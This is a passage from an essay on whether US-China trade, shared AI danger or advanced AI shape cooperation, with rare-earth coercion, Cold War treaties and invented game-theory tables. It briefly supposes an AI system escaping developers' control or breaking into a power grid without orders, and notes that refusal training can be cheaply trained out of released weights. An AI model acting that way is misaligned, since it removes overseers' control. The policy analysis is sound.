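Both camps can cite this episode. A defender of trade ties would say that two governments in a bitter quarrel hurt each other, saw how much worse it could get, and stopped within seven months without using military force. Gartzke and colleagues' argument about costly signals fits too, since each government learned how much pain the other would accept. A follower of Hirschman would reply that the trade war was possible only because the two countries depended on each other. American tariffs work by threatening China's access to a market it needs, and Chinese licences work by threatening factories that can't run without magnets.

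Both governments knew in April 2025 that they depended on each other, yet both escalated then and again in the autumn. Dependence didn't prevent the attacks, which supports the Hirschman side on this point, though it probably limited how long they lasted. The US also lowered tariffs and eased export rules after China restricted magnets, which would encourage any government to try such a measure again. China has since used one against Japan. In August 2026 its exports of unwrought tungsten to Japan were 94.7% lower than a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

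Nothing in the episode suggests that coercion brought the two countries closer to war. Economic pressure may even have substituted for military pressure. The coercion view is more convincing as a claim that dependence leads to disputes than as a claim that it leads to wars.

A truce that rests on mutual damage may also weaken over time, because both governments are working to reduce the damage they would suffer. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price well above the market price. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the United States was highly sensitive in 2025 and is trying not to stay vulnerable. Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence will be slow. After China held back rare earths in a dispute in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer and cut China's share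 of its imports from about 90% to about 60%, but China could still put pressure on Japan sixteen years later.

### Reducing only the dangerous dependencies

Most people who worry about coercion don't want to end trade. In a 2013 Project Syndicate article, Hans Kundnani described a distinction that Thomas Wright, then at the Brookings Institution, had drawn between good and bad interdependence. Wright counted trade, most foreign investment and educational exchanges as good because they make relations more stable. He thought financial imbalances, energy and cyber links could make relations less stable, and he wanted governments to create "zones of autonomy" in those areas. Rare earths show that some trade belongs in the bad category too. A better test than the sector is whether the supplier could stop a delivery and whether the buyer would be in trouble before it found another source.

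By that test, depending on China for most of the goods that automation could bring home is harmless. Using robots to make washing machines in Kentucky removes a dependence that Beijing could hardly exploit, but the robots' motors probably contain rare-earth magnets. Automated factories could therefore reduce total imports from China while making the United States more dependent on the few Chinese products that are hardest to replace, unless magnet production outside China grows at least as fast as demand.

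Reducing even a dangerous dependence can alarm the other side, because it can't see what the precaution is for. A government that stockpiles metals and builds its own magnet plants may want only to be safe from blackmail, but it would do the same if it were preparing for a blockade or a war. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safe make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Kundnani asked whether China and the United States might reduce their interdependence to make a war "less suicidal" if they had to fight one. Each could find that prudent for itself but would be alarmed to see the other do it.

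In RealClearPolicy's *The Case for Returning U.S. Manufacturing from China*, Harry Moser and Daniel O'Hara argue that American manufacturing should come home because a stronger United States would deter China. Moser founded the Reshoring Initiative, which promotes the return of manufacturing, and O'Hara volunteers there. They also fear that a self-sufficient China would feel emboldened to move against Taiwan, because it would no longer have American business to lose. A Chinese strategist could apply the same reasoning to the United States and conclude that self-sufficiency would make it more dangerous too.

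A government can soften the dilemma by being careful about what it protects. Stockpiling magnets leaves the other side's economy untouched. Trying to make the other side more dependent at the same time is harder to read as defence, and Moser and O'Hara quote a German government strategy paper that attributes that combination to China.

### Should firms leave China?

Moser and O'Hara address companies as well as governments. They estimate the annual chance of a major geopolitical supply disruption at 3.5% for Chinese sources, 0.4% for Mexican ones and 0.05% for American ones. For Chinese sources, that means about a 30% chance of at least one disruption over ten years. They also calculate that, when companies count all their costs and not just the factory price, 30% of products are already more profitable to source in the United States, and 50% would be with a 25% tariff. These figures come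 from an organisation that exists to promote reshoring, and the 3.5% rests on an estimate of the risk of a Chinese move against Taiwan, which nobody can measure well.

Simon Johnson and his co-authors made a more political case in Project Syndicate in December 2023. They argued that *Wandel durch Handel*, the German policy of seeking change through trade, had failed with both Russia and China and had left democracies as the more dependent side. The European Union paid Russia €140 billion for energy in the year after the invasion of Ukraine began. They expected a showdown with China and told American companies to move their supply chains while they still had time. They also complained that China seemed willing to sell Russia missile components, though Christensen thinks China held back from large arms sales. Together, these claims suggest that trade dependence restrained China somewhat, but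 less than supporters of such ties hoped.

For a single firm, leaving is a kind of insurance that may well be worth the price. The two sides disagree about how it affects everyone else. Johnson and his co-authors think that companies which stay harm their country, because their profits depend on a rival's goodwill. But Moser and O'Hara concede that total decoupling would make war more likely, because neither government would have much left to lose. If so, every firm that leaves protects itself from a war but makes that war slightly more likely.

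### Freer to negotiate on AI, or less interested?

A government that needs its rival's magnets, like one that needs its rival's trade in general, may accept weak terms on AI or let a breach go. At Busan, Washington did suspend an export-control rule as part of a bargain that included rare earths. Ending the dependence would remove this pressure, but also any trade reward for signing. Whether a government signs might then depend on a simple comparison:

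$$A + T > C$$

$A$ is the value of the AI agreement itself to the government, which comes mainly from reducing a danger. $T$, as before, is the reward tied to the agreement, and $C$ is what the government expects to concede under economic pressure if it signs while dependent. Ending dependence sets both $T$ and $C$ to zero, leaving only $A$. The numbers in the table are invented.

| $A$ | $T$ | $C$ | Signs while dependent? | Signs once independent? |
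|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 50 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| −5 | 30 | 10 | Yes | No |

In the top row, the government is willing to cooperate but avoids negotiations because it fears pressure, so independence lets it negotiate more freely. In the middle row, it signs either way, but once independent it has less to lose by cheating later. In the bottom row, it would rather not limit its AI development and signs only for the trade, so independence gives it less reason to sign. Coercion theorists tend to have the top row in mind, and defenders of trade ties the bottom one.

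Automation would probably affect the two countries differently. If the United States made its own appliances, it would lose ordinary trade, which makes up much of $T$, but still need magnets, which make up much of $C$. Losing the American market would hurt China, but it would also weaken tariffs, Washington's main means of pressure in 2025. Beijing might then find it easier to sign an AI agreement that it wanted for its own reasons, and Washington would have less to offer or threaten if Beijing didn't want one.

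## The case that shared danger matters more than trade

A government might want an AI agreement even without a trade reward. People who stress shared danger expect the United States and China to limit AI if each fears what AI could do to it, however much they trade. Their best evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union reached several agreements on nuclear weapons even though they hardly traded.

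### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

In the late 1950s, most supporters of disarmament thought it would either follow a general easing of tension or bring one about. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued instead that military matters themselves offered room for cooperation "even between potential enemies". Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains that this was bold because most people assumed the superpowers' interests clashed most sharply over weapons, though even committed cold warriors accepted that the two could bargain over some things.

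Surprise attack was the central example. If each side keeps its bombers on open airfields, where a first strike could destroy them, both know that whoever strikes first would do far better in a war. In a crisis, even a government that doesn't want war might attack because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Both sides would be safer if both moved their weapons to submarines or hardened silos, and they wouldn't have to like or trust each other to benefit.

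This kind of arms control doesn't necessarily reduce the number of weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (1960) saw some merit in weapons that could devastate a country but not destroy its missiles, since they give nobody a reason to strike first. The same logic implies that a government should want its enemy's missiles to be safe from attack, though Jervis notes that early writers rarely said so. Schelling's *The Future of Arms Control* describes the aims as making war less likely, limiting it if it comes, and reducing the costs and risks of preparing for it. Enemies can share these aims even if they don't trade.

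### Which AI dangers both countries share

Loss of control is the clearest shared danger. If developers could no longer stop an AI system that could spread across computer networks or attack infrastructure, the damage would probably cross borders. A government therefore has a reason to care how carefully its rival trains AI, even if it has no sympathy for the rival's people.

Both governments also have reason to fear misuse of AI by third parties such as terrorists and criminals. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection of papers on AI that can match people at most important tasks, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power with such AI would still have to fear retaliation. It couldn't test a perfect first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. He worries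 more that AI will help individuals and small groups build biological or chemical weapons.

A third shared danger is that one side will mistake an accident for an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which helped convince President Kennedy that the crisis had become too dangerous to continue. An AI system that broke into a foreign power grid without orders could cause a similar misunderstanding, and the government responsible might not know what had happened. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 is meant for this kind of problem.

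Falling behind is a different kind of danger. If the United States and China each fear the other taking the lead, no agreement can give both what they want, although each might tolerate a verified tie. That fear can also create a shared danger. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that a government might attack its rival's AI facilities because it believes, even wrongly, that the rival is close to a decisive advantage.

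### How much danger is enough?

An invented example shows how these dangers interact. Two governments each decide whether to train a risky new system. Training brings a country 30 in economic and military gains. Each training run also has a small chance of causing a disaster that would set each country back 1,000, whoever caused it. A country that holds back while its rival trains loses a further 20 in influence. The table shows one country's average result.

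| Chance of disaster per run | Neither trains | Only this country trains | Only the rival trains | Both train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 20 | −30 | 10 |
| 2% | 0 | 10 | −40 | −10 |
| 4% | 0 | −10 | −60 | −50 |

At a 1% risk, both countries do better by racing than by stopping, so neither wants an agreement. At 2%, each country does better by training, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had trained. They then need an agreement with a penalty for cheating, and the loss of trade could be that penalty.

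At a 4% risk, neither government wants to train if the other holds back. But a government that expects its rival to train will train too, because −50 is better than −60. This is the surprise-attack problem again. Each government mainly needs confidence that the other is holding back, so inspections would help much more than a threat to cut trade. At this level of risk, the governments would race only because they fear falling behind. Without the extra loss of 20, a government would hold back even if its rival trained, and even with that loss, it would hold back whatever its rival did once the risk exceeded 5%.

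The shared-danger view is most convincing when both governments think the danger is severe. When the danger is moderate, trade can still determine whether they cooperate.

### Four agreements and very little trade

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The hotline agreement of June 1963 created a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, largely because the governments couldn't agree on inspections.

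In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two more agreements. SALT I froze each side's offensive nuclear forces at their existing levels for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty permanently limited missile defences (Stackhouse, 2013, *Détente or Razryadka?*). The ABM Treaty fits Schelling's reasoning well. Each government agreed to leave most of its own territory undefended, which reassured the other that it could still retaliate and so had no need to strike early.

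| Agreement | Date signed | US–Soviet trade in the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 1963 | $31 million |
| Partial Test Ban | August 1963 | $31 million |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | May 1972 | about $200 million |

The 1962 figure comes from Commerce Department data in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *East-West Trade* (1964). Trade had fallen by more than half from its 1961 total of $66 million shortly before the two governments negotiated the hotline. American firms sold ten times as much to Yugoslavia in 1962 as to the Soviet Union. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the senators that Soviet imports from all Western industrial countries came to about 0.5% of Soviet national output.

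US–Soviet trade was still less than 1% of American foreign trade in 1971, according to *U.S.-Soviet Commercial Relations* (Hardt and Holliday, 1973), a study for Congress. The United States imported as much from Canada in a week as from the Soviet Union in a year. American imports from China in 2024 were more than a thousand times the US–Soviet trade of 1962, even after adjusting for inflation. The United States and China could lose most of their trade and still have far more than Washington and Moscow had when they signed these treaties.

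Rivals can therefore reach arms agreements without much trade, but shared danger alone may not be enough. Both superpowers had nuclear weapons by 1949, but they signed no treaty limiting them until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders. The agreements were also less demanding than verified limits on AI training would be. The test ban allowed underground testing, and SALT I let each side put more warheads on its missiles.

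Jervis offers another explanation for the later successes. The greatest progress in arms control coincided with Mikhail Gorbachev's internal reforms, which Jervis thinks contributed more than clever proposals or new technology. If he is right, an agreement may depend on what kind of government each country has, which neither fear nor trade can easily change.

### Linkage, grain and Jackson–Vanik

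The agreements of 1972 are a less clear test than those of 1963, because trade was part of the wider bargain. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, linked progress on one issue to progress on others, and Soviet leaders wanted Western machinery and technology to modernise their industry. Willis Armstrong, a State Department official, described the resulting agreements as a way to build "a vested interest on both sides" in reducing tension.

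Maurice Stans, the commerce secretary, visited Moscow six months before the 1972 summit and predicted a large increase in trade. The summit set up a commission to negotiate a trade agreement. The two governments signed the agreement on 18 October and expected it to triple trade within three years. Brezhnev therefore had good reason to expect more trade when he signed SALT I. Under Copeland's theory, this expectation could matter more than the small volume of trade in 1971.

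The grain sales of 1972 superficially resemble a reward for signing. On 8 July the United States agreed to extend the Soviet Union credit for grain, and Soviet buyers ordered about 440 million bushels of American wheat that summer, roughly a quarter of the crop. They paid about $1.63 a bushel while the American price rose from $1.69 to $2.49. The US government covered the difference with subsidies to exporters, which cost about $300 million.

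But the low price was probably not a deliberate diplomatic gift. Soviet buyers kept the size of their orders secret, and American officials said nobody had known how much grain the Soviets needed. The Soviet Union also turned to the United States only when other suppliers could not sell it enough, as it had in 1963. Kennedy approved the 1963 sale in October, two months after the test ban, and exporters expected to ship $111 million of wheat by the following June, more than three times the entire trade of 1962. In both cases, large sales came after the arms agreements. Waltz would expect this order, and Hardt and Holliday found it in previous attempts to improve relations, with political understandings coming before commerce.

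Congress then disrupted the trade bargain. The Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 denied normal tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main aim was to help Soviet Jews leave. Moscow rejected the 1972 trade agreement in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

The economic damage is harder to judge. Brezhnev said in December 1976 that the restrictions in the act had cost American firms $2 billion in orders. American imports from the Soviet Union did fall, from $334 million in 1974 to $266 million in 1975. But Daniel (1977), in *Probable Impact on U.S. Trade*, found that 93% of the 1974 imports had entered duty-free or with little extra tariff. Normal tariff rates would have helped mainly by removing an insult, which might have encouraged Moscow to push trade harder. American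 grain exports there continued regardless, exceeding $1.1 billion in 1975, 32% more than in 1973, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission.

Both governments largely kept to their arms agreements after the trade agreement collapsed, which suggests that those agreements didn't rest on the promise of trade. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Both governments also continued to respect SALT I's limits after they expired in 1977, and they signed SALT II in 1979. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended what support remained. Copeland would count the invasion itself as a consequence of the broken trade promise. Even so, both governments largely kept to SALT II's limits for several years, including during President Carter's partial grain embargo.

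Trade may have helped the two sides reach the 1972 deal, but it probably wasn't why they started negotiating. The SALT talks opened in November 1969, when, by Hardt and Holliday's account, the Nixon administration was making no major effort to expand Soviet trade. The record after 1975 also suggests that an agreement can last after the economic reward that accompanied it ends, provided each side still finds the agreement useful.

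### The repeated game with a more valuable agreement

In the repeated game from the section on trade ties, cheating brought a one-off gain of 100, and future years together counted for 4 times the yearly benefit. With the agreement worth 10 a year, a fall in trade from 30 to 10 a year made cheating worthwhile. If both governments fear AI more, the agreement is worth more to them. Suppose it is worth 20 a year. After the same fall in trade, a cheater gives up

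$$4 \times (20 + 10) = 120$$

which is more than 100, so the agreement survives. Other cases are less reassuring:

| Agreement, per year | Trade, per year | Gain from cheating | A cheater gives up | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 80 | No |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 | No |
| 30 | 0 | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| 20 | 10 | 150 | 120 | No |
| 200 | 30 | 1,000 | 920 | No |

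An agreement worth 20 a year still needs a little trade to support it, and only one worth more than 25 a year can hold without any. The fifth row shows the reverse case, where AI advances so that a secret lead is worth 150 and the agreement fails, even though neither side has become less afraid. Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that competition already pushes companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. A larger prize would add to that pressure.

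Better AI is likely to raise both the danger and the prize. In the last row, both are ten times as large as in the second row, and the agreement fails even with trade at its original level of 30 a year, because it would need trade worth 50. There is no reason for US–China trade to grow as fast as the stakes in AI, so trade matters less as those stakes rise. That supports the claim that danger matters more than trade, although the danger in this row isn't great enough to sustain the agreement either.

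The table leaves out the harm a secret project could do to the cheater itself, whether or not the project is detected. In the second row, an agreement holds only if the chance of detection is above 83%. If the cheater also expects to suffer 30 from this harm, the threshold falls to 58%. This effect is strongest for loss of control. It is weaker for misuse by third parties, because a government might think it can keep a secret model out of their hands.

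### What if the governments disagree about the danger?

This argument assumes that both governments see the danger, but one sceptical government is enough to break an agreement. Suppose an AI agreement is worth 20 a year to one government and only 5 to the other, which doubts the danger. With trade at 10 a year, the sceptical government gains 100 by cheating and gives up 60, so it cheats. With trade at 30, it would give up 140 by cheating, so it keeps the agreement. Trade is therefore especially useful when the two governments disagree about the danger, because a sceptical government can still value the trade.

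In early 2025 the two governments sounded different on AI safety. At Davos in January, Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, compared AI safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. In Paris a month later, the American vice president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Speeches like these are weak evidence of what governments believe, because a country that thinks it is behind has a reason to praise caution and one that thinks it is ahead has a reason to dismiss it.

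By May 2026 the American position had moved closer to China's on the danger of non-state actors obtaining powerful AI models. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models out of those actors' hands. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) lists similar shared risks from a Chinese perspective, including misuse of powerful models and attacks on financial systems and critical infrastructure. It also observes that Bessent's framing steers the dialogue away from limits on what the two governments themselves do.

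Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead, and said the country could hold these talks because it was in the lead. Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced chips to a country that could copy them and leap ahead. If American willingness to talk depends on a lead, that willingness may shrink as China catches up. Fudan University cites a Stanford report in which the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark in March 2026.

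Even a protocol against misuse might burden China more than the United States. Chinese companies publish many models that anyone can download, and developers around the world build on them. The leading American companies mostly keep their models private, so the United States would give up less if keeping models from criminals meant publishing fewer of them.

American researchers also disagree among themselves about both the size of the danger and its source. Brundage thinks the problem is the speed of the race. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks the greater risk is a long period in which neither government knows how capable the other's AI is, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. A government that accepted her argument could agree with Brundage that AI is dangerous and still refuse to slow down.

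Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, doubt that traditional arms control suits AI, because military and civilian systems are often identical and inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies would join partly to sell to governments at higher prices and to avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. The proposal starts from a shared danger, but it relies on market access to make companies comply. That incentive would weaken if American and Chinese AI companies no longer wanted to sell in each other's countries.

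## The case that advanced AI could remove most gains from trade

Robots that make washing machines in Kentucky remove one product from US–China trade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, might remove most products at once if combined with capable robots. A country that led in this technology might then need almost nothing from others and have little economic reason to accept common rules.

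*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), a forum post whose author calls it fairly speculative, draws a parallel between workers and countries. Workers have had leverage over governments because the economy needed their labour, and countries have supported common rules because trade under those rules made them richer. If AGI makes labour unnecessary, workers lose their leverage. If it gives one country an overwhelming lead in productivity, other countries may have little to offer it, and the leader could replace general rules with separate bargains on its own terms.

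The post distinguishes maritime powers, which depend on trade, from continental powers, which aim for self-sufficiency. In *By Land or by Sea*, the historian Paine (2025) warns that the United States will probably fail if it turns continental by erecting barriers and threatening its neighbours. Her model is Britain, which grew rich from trade and industry during the Napoleonic Wars. If AGI made a self-sufficient country richer than a trading one, her advice would lose much of its economic basis.

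The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* says that industrialisation has usually started with factories that use cheap labour to make clothes for customers in rich countries. Those customers don't care who made their clothes, so the whole market would move to robots as soon as robots were cheaper. Poor countries could still sell natural resources, but a small elite can keep that income for itself, and rivals may fight over it. Cheap AI might also help poor countries build industries for their own consumers, though the essay is pessimistic overall. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz gave a similar warning in 2021 about countries that rely on cheap labour, according to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). The warning applies less to China, which has moved well beyond making clothes.

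AI could also weaken the groups inside each country that want trade to continue. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an extreme scenario in which output and military power no longer depend on population, and elites no longer need workers. In that scenario, a government would have little reason to fear layoffs at export factories, because the factories would employ hardly anyone.

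### Chips and shirts

A large lead does not by itself end the gains from trade. Suppose country A needs 1 hour of work to make a chip and 2 hours to make a shirt, while country B needs 4 hours and 3 hours. A is better at both, but it gives up two chips for every shirt it makes, while B gives up only three-quarters of a chip. If they trade one chip for one shirt, A gets a shirt for 1 hour of work instead of 2, and B gets a chip for 3 hours instead of 4. Economists call this comparative advantage. Each country gains by specialising in what it can make while giving up the least of other goods, even if its partner is better at everything.

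To see how large the gains are, suppose A has 1,000 hours of work available and B has 3,000, and each spends half its income on each good. The table shows what each country can consume in four cases.

| Case | A's hours per chip and shirt | B's hours per chip and shirt | A alone | A with trade | B alone | B with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 500 chips, 250 shirts | 500 chips, 500 shirts | 375 chips, 500 shirts | 500 chips, 500 shirts |
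| B matches A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 500 chips, 250 shirts | No change | 1,500 chips, 750 shirts | No change |
| B is half as fast as A at both | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 500 chips, 250 shirts | No change | 750 chips, 375 shirts | No change |
| A becomes 100 times faster | 0.01 and 0.02 | 4 and 3 | 50,000 chips, 25,000 shirts | No change | 375 chips, 500 shirts | 1,000 chips, 500 shirts |

If automation lets B make a chip in 1 hour and a shirt in 2, as A does, both countries give up two chips to make a shirt, and neither gains by trading. The same is true if B needs 2 hours and 4 hours, even though A is still twice as fast at both, because the countries gain from trade only if they give up different numbers of chips per shirt.

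If A becomes 100 times faster and B stays the same, relative costs still differ and trade can continue. But B can make at most 1,000 shirts and A now wants 25,000, so A has to make nearly all of its own. The market price therefore settles at A's cost of two chips per shirt, and A gains nothing from trade. B gains a lot, getting 1,000 chips for 500 shirts. Even if A could hold the price down to one chip, buying 500 shirts would save it only 5 hours of work, compared with 500 hours before it sped up.

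A's gain disappears in this case because B is now too small relative to A to add noticeably to its supply of shirts. If B also had 100 times as many workers, trade would double A's supply of shirts, as it did at the start. An overwhelming lead can therefore leave the weaker country dependent on trade that the leader could end without losing anything. Hirschman would expect the leader to use that power. The threat of losing trade would help hold the weaker country, but not the leader, to an AI agreement.

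This kind of lopsided dependence is more likely between the United States and a country without advanced AI than between the United States and China. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht worries about the 193 countries that have no developer of frontier AI (the most capable AI of the day). He expects them to fall behind because they would get the best models late or on poor terms and have little to offer in return. The United States and China both build advanced AI, so they would probably run similar software on similar robots, which makes their relative costs more likely to converge.

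### When a rival catches up

Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, showed how converging costs could hurt the United States. In his example, American workers are 40 times as productive as Chinese workers in the good that the United States exports, and two and a half times as productive in the good that China exports. China has ten times as many workers. Trade doubles real income in both countries. Chinese workers then become 16 times as productive in America's export good. Americans are still two and a half times as productive in both goods, but the relative costs of the two goods are now the same in both countries, so trade stops. American income per head falls by half, to its level without trade, while Chinese income per head doubles.

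Chinese progress in goods that China already exports increases American gains from trade, because it makes American imports cheaper. The effect of automation on these gains therefore depends on the country and industry being automated. Robots in Chinese clothing factories would increase what Americans gain from trade, while AI that helped China make advanced chips would reduce it. Robots in American clothing factories would also reduce the gains from trade, but Americans would be better off overall because they could make cheap shirts at home.

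Samuelson's result depends on there being only two countries. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) simulated 75 economies and 19 manufacturing industries. When Chinese productivity grew at the same rate in every industry, other countries gained 0.01% on average. When it grew by the same average amount but fastest in China's weakest industries, they gained 0.42%, and the United States also did better. The gains depend on how China compares with all the suppliers in a market, not with the United States alone. Many countries were already good at making clothes, but few were good at making computers, so improvements in China's computer industry helped buyers more than improvements in its clothing industry.

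Advanced AI could weaken this reply, because many countries might catch up in the scarce industries at the same time. In the model, gains from trade are smallest when China's relative costs match the average of all the other suppliers. Some gains remain even then, because producers in each country still differ in how well they make particular varieties of a product.

The same simulation puts the average gain from including China in world trade at only 0.13%, and China's own gain at 3.72%. If the gains are that small for most countries, losing them might not change government policy much. But these figures compare two fully adjusted worlds, one that trades with China and one that doesn't. They leave out the losses from a sudden break, which are the ones that matter in Copeland's argument and in the magnet shortage of 2025.

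### What machines would still need

If countries had identical robots, trade would depend more on energy prices and mineral deposits than on wages. Suppose a tonne of aluminium takes 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $40 per megawatt-hour in one country and $80 in the other. The first country could make aluminium for $560 less per tonne, easily enough to pay for shipping. Shirts take so little electricity that each country would make its own.

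Scale would also be a reason to trade. If a chip plant costs $20 billion to build and can supply two countries, each saves $10 billion by sharing it, even if both could run it equally well. Buyers may also want variety, such as a choice between American and Chinese cars, even if neither country is better at making cars.

Leicht lists goods that countries without frontier AI could still sell to those that have it, including Dutch lithography machines (which print the patterns on advanced chips), South Korean memory, Taiwanese chips, and sites and electricity for data centres. Germany, Italy and Japan have manufacturing skills that AI companies would need to turn designs into robots and medicines. He expects these positions to last long enough for countries to reinvest what they earn, but not forever.

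In the essay *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue that AI will frustrate governments that want to avoid depending on others. Middle powers may fall further behind the great powers, but the great powers will keep relying on outside resources and other countries. They conclude that governments should manage dependence rather than try to escape it.

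That is a good reply to the claim that trade would end, but it gives less hope that trade will support cooperation. Robots would first replace imports that neither country can use as leverage, leaving chokepoints such as advanced chips and rare earths in place. The two governments could end up with much less to lose overall but about as many ways to hurt each other.

The essay appears in a volume edited by the historian Hal Brands, who argues that stability in the age of AGI will rest on American advantage. Alnajar, who reviewed the volume, notes that another contributor, Mark Leonard, expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase the advantage of developing it first. If Leonard is right, the overwhelming national lead feared in the forum post won't last. But AI that everyone can buy would also make the two countries' relative costs more similar, so American gains from trade with China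 could still shrink.

### Buying or taking

Trade gives less reason for peace if a country can get more by taking things than by buying them. Conquest damages credit, as Angell described. It also yields little in a modern economy because most income comes from people's work, and it is hard to force skilled people to work well. AI could shift income from people to land, minerals, power plants and machines, which are easier to seize.

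Suppose a country earns 100 a year, 70 from work and 30 from property. A conqueror might capture a tenth of the income from work and four-fifths of the income from property, or 31 in total. If AI shifts the split to 10 from work and 90 from property, the conqueror would capture 73. An occupation that costs 50 a year would lose money in the first case and make money in the second. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the change is plausible.

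There are good objections to this. A defender could wreck its own machines and data centres before losing them. A country with AGI could probably also buy minerals cheaply, since many sellers would have lost their other exports. And because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, either would lose far more by invading the other than it could gain in property. The danger is greater for places that own something valuable and can't defend it alone. Taiwan is an example because of its chip plants, though a war might well destroy them.

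### Promises from a country that is pulling ahead

A fast shift in power creates a separate danger, even if both countries would gain from an agreement. A government that is about to become much stronger can promise to treat its rival fairly, but it may have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. The rival can foresee this and may refuse to sign, or even attack while it still has a chance.

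For example, suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year. As in the earlier repeated game, all future years together are worth 4 times the yearly sum, so the total at stake is 500. Today each state has an even chance of winning a war that would give the winner everything and cost each side 50. For state B, fighting is worth

$$0.5 \times 500 - 50 = 200$$

State A could offer B 45 a year, which is worth 225 to B and leaves A with 275. Both would prefer that to war. But suppose A will have powerful AI next year, which will cut B's chance of winning to 10%. Fighting would then be worth

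$$0.1 \times 500 - 50 = 0$$

to B, so A could stop paying and B would have to accept it. If B expects this, even an offer of the whole 100 this year isn't enough, because B would get 100 by waiting and 200 by fighting now.

Trade could make A's promise believable. If B would stop trading after a breach, and that trade is worth 60 a year to A, A won't break a promise that costs it 45 to keep. If AI reduces the value of that trade to 5, A will break the promise. AI could therefore make one country much stronger and also remove an important penalty for abusing that strength.

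An AI agreement that depends on later goodwill has the same weakness. A government that expects to fall behind has reason to reject it or cheat early, while one that expects to lead can sign it now and break it later.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They cite the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that a shift in power can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything. The usual ways of making promises believable work poorly here:

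- **Public pledges.** American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.
- **Spending money now to show good intentions.** An aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would spend the money too.
- **Depositing assets that the country forfeits if it breaks its word.** This gives a real reason to comply, but a sum that looks huge today might be trivial after years of AI-driven growth.

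Patell and Guest add that a government's aims can change along with its power. Even if Chinese leaders trusted the current American president, they might not trust the next one, or the same president with far more power.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a government would launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss AI far more capable than people as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip industry.

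AI might make promises easier to keep. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, carrying out an agreed action when certain conditions arise. It also warns that this ability could create new risks, and a government could presumably use it to make threats as well as promises. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers keep as much leverage as they can while AI improves, and use it to ensure that superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. Patell and Guest similarly discuss having American developers train their systems to respect other countries' sovereignty.

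But anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train such refusals away. A rival would also have to know that no secret model exists without them. And a commitment that the model's owner couldn't remove would be dangerous if it were badly written.

Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival won't be certain that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage, or that the advantage would last. Suppose that, in the example, A hands over the whole 100 this year and promises 45 a year afterwards. B does better by waiting if it thinks there is at least a 56% chance of receiving those later payments, either because A keeps its word or because the expected shift in power never comes.

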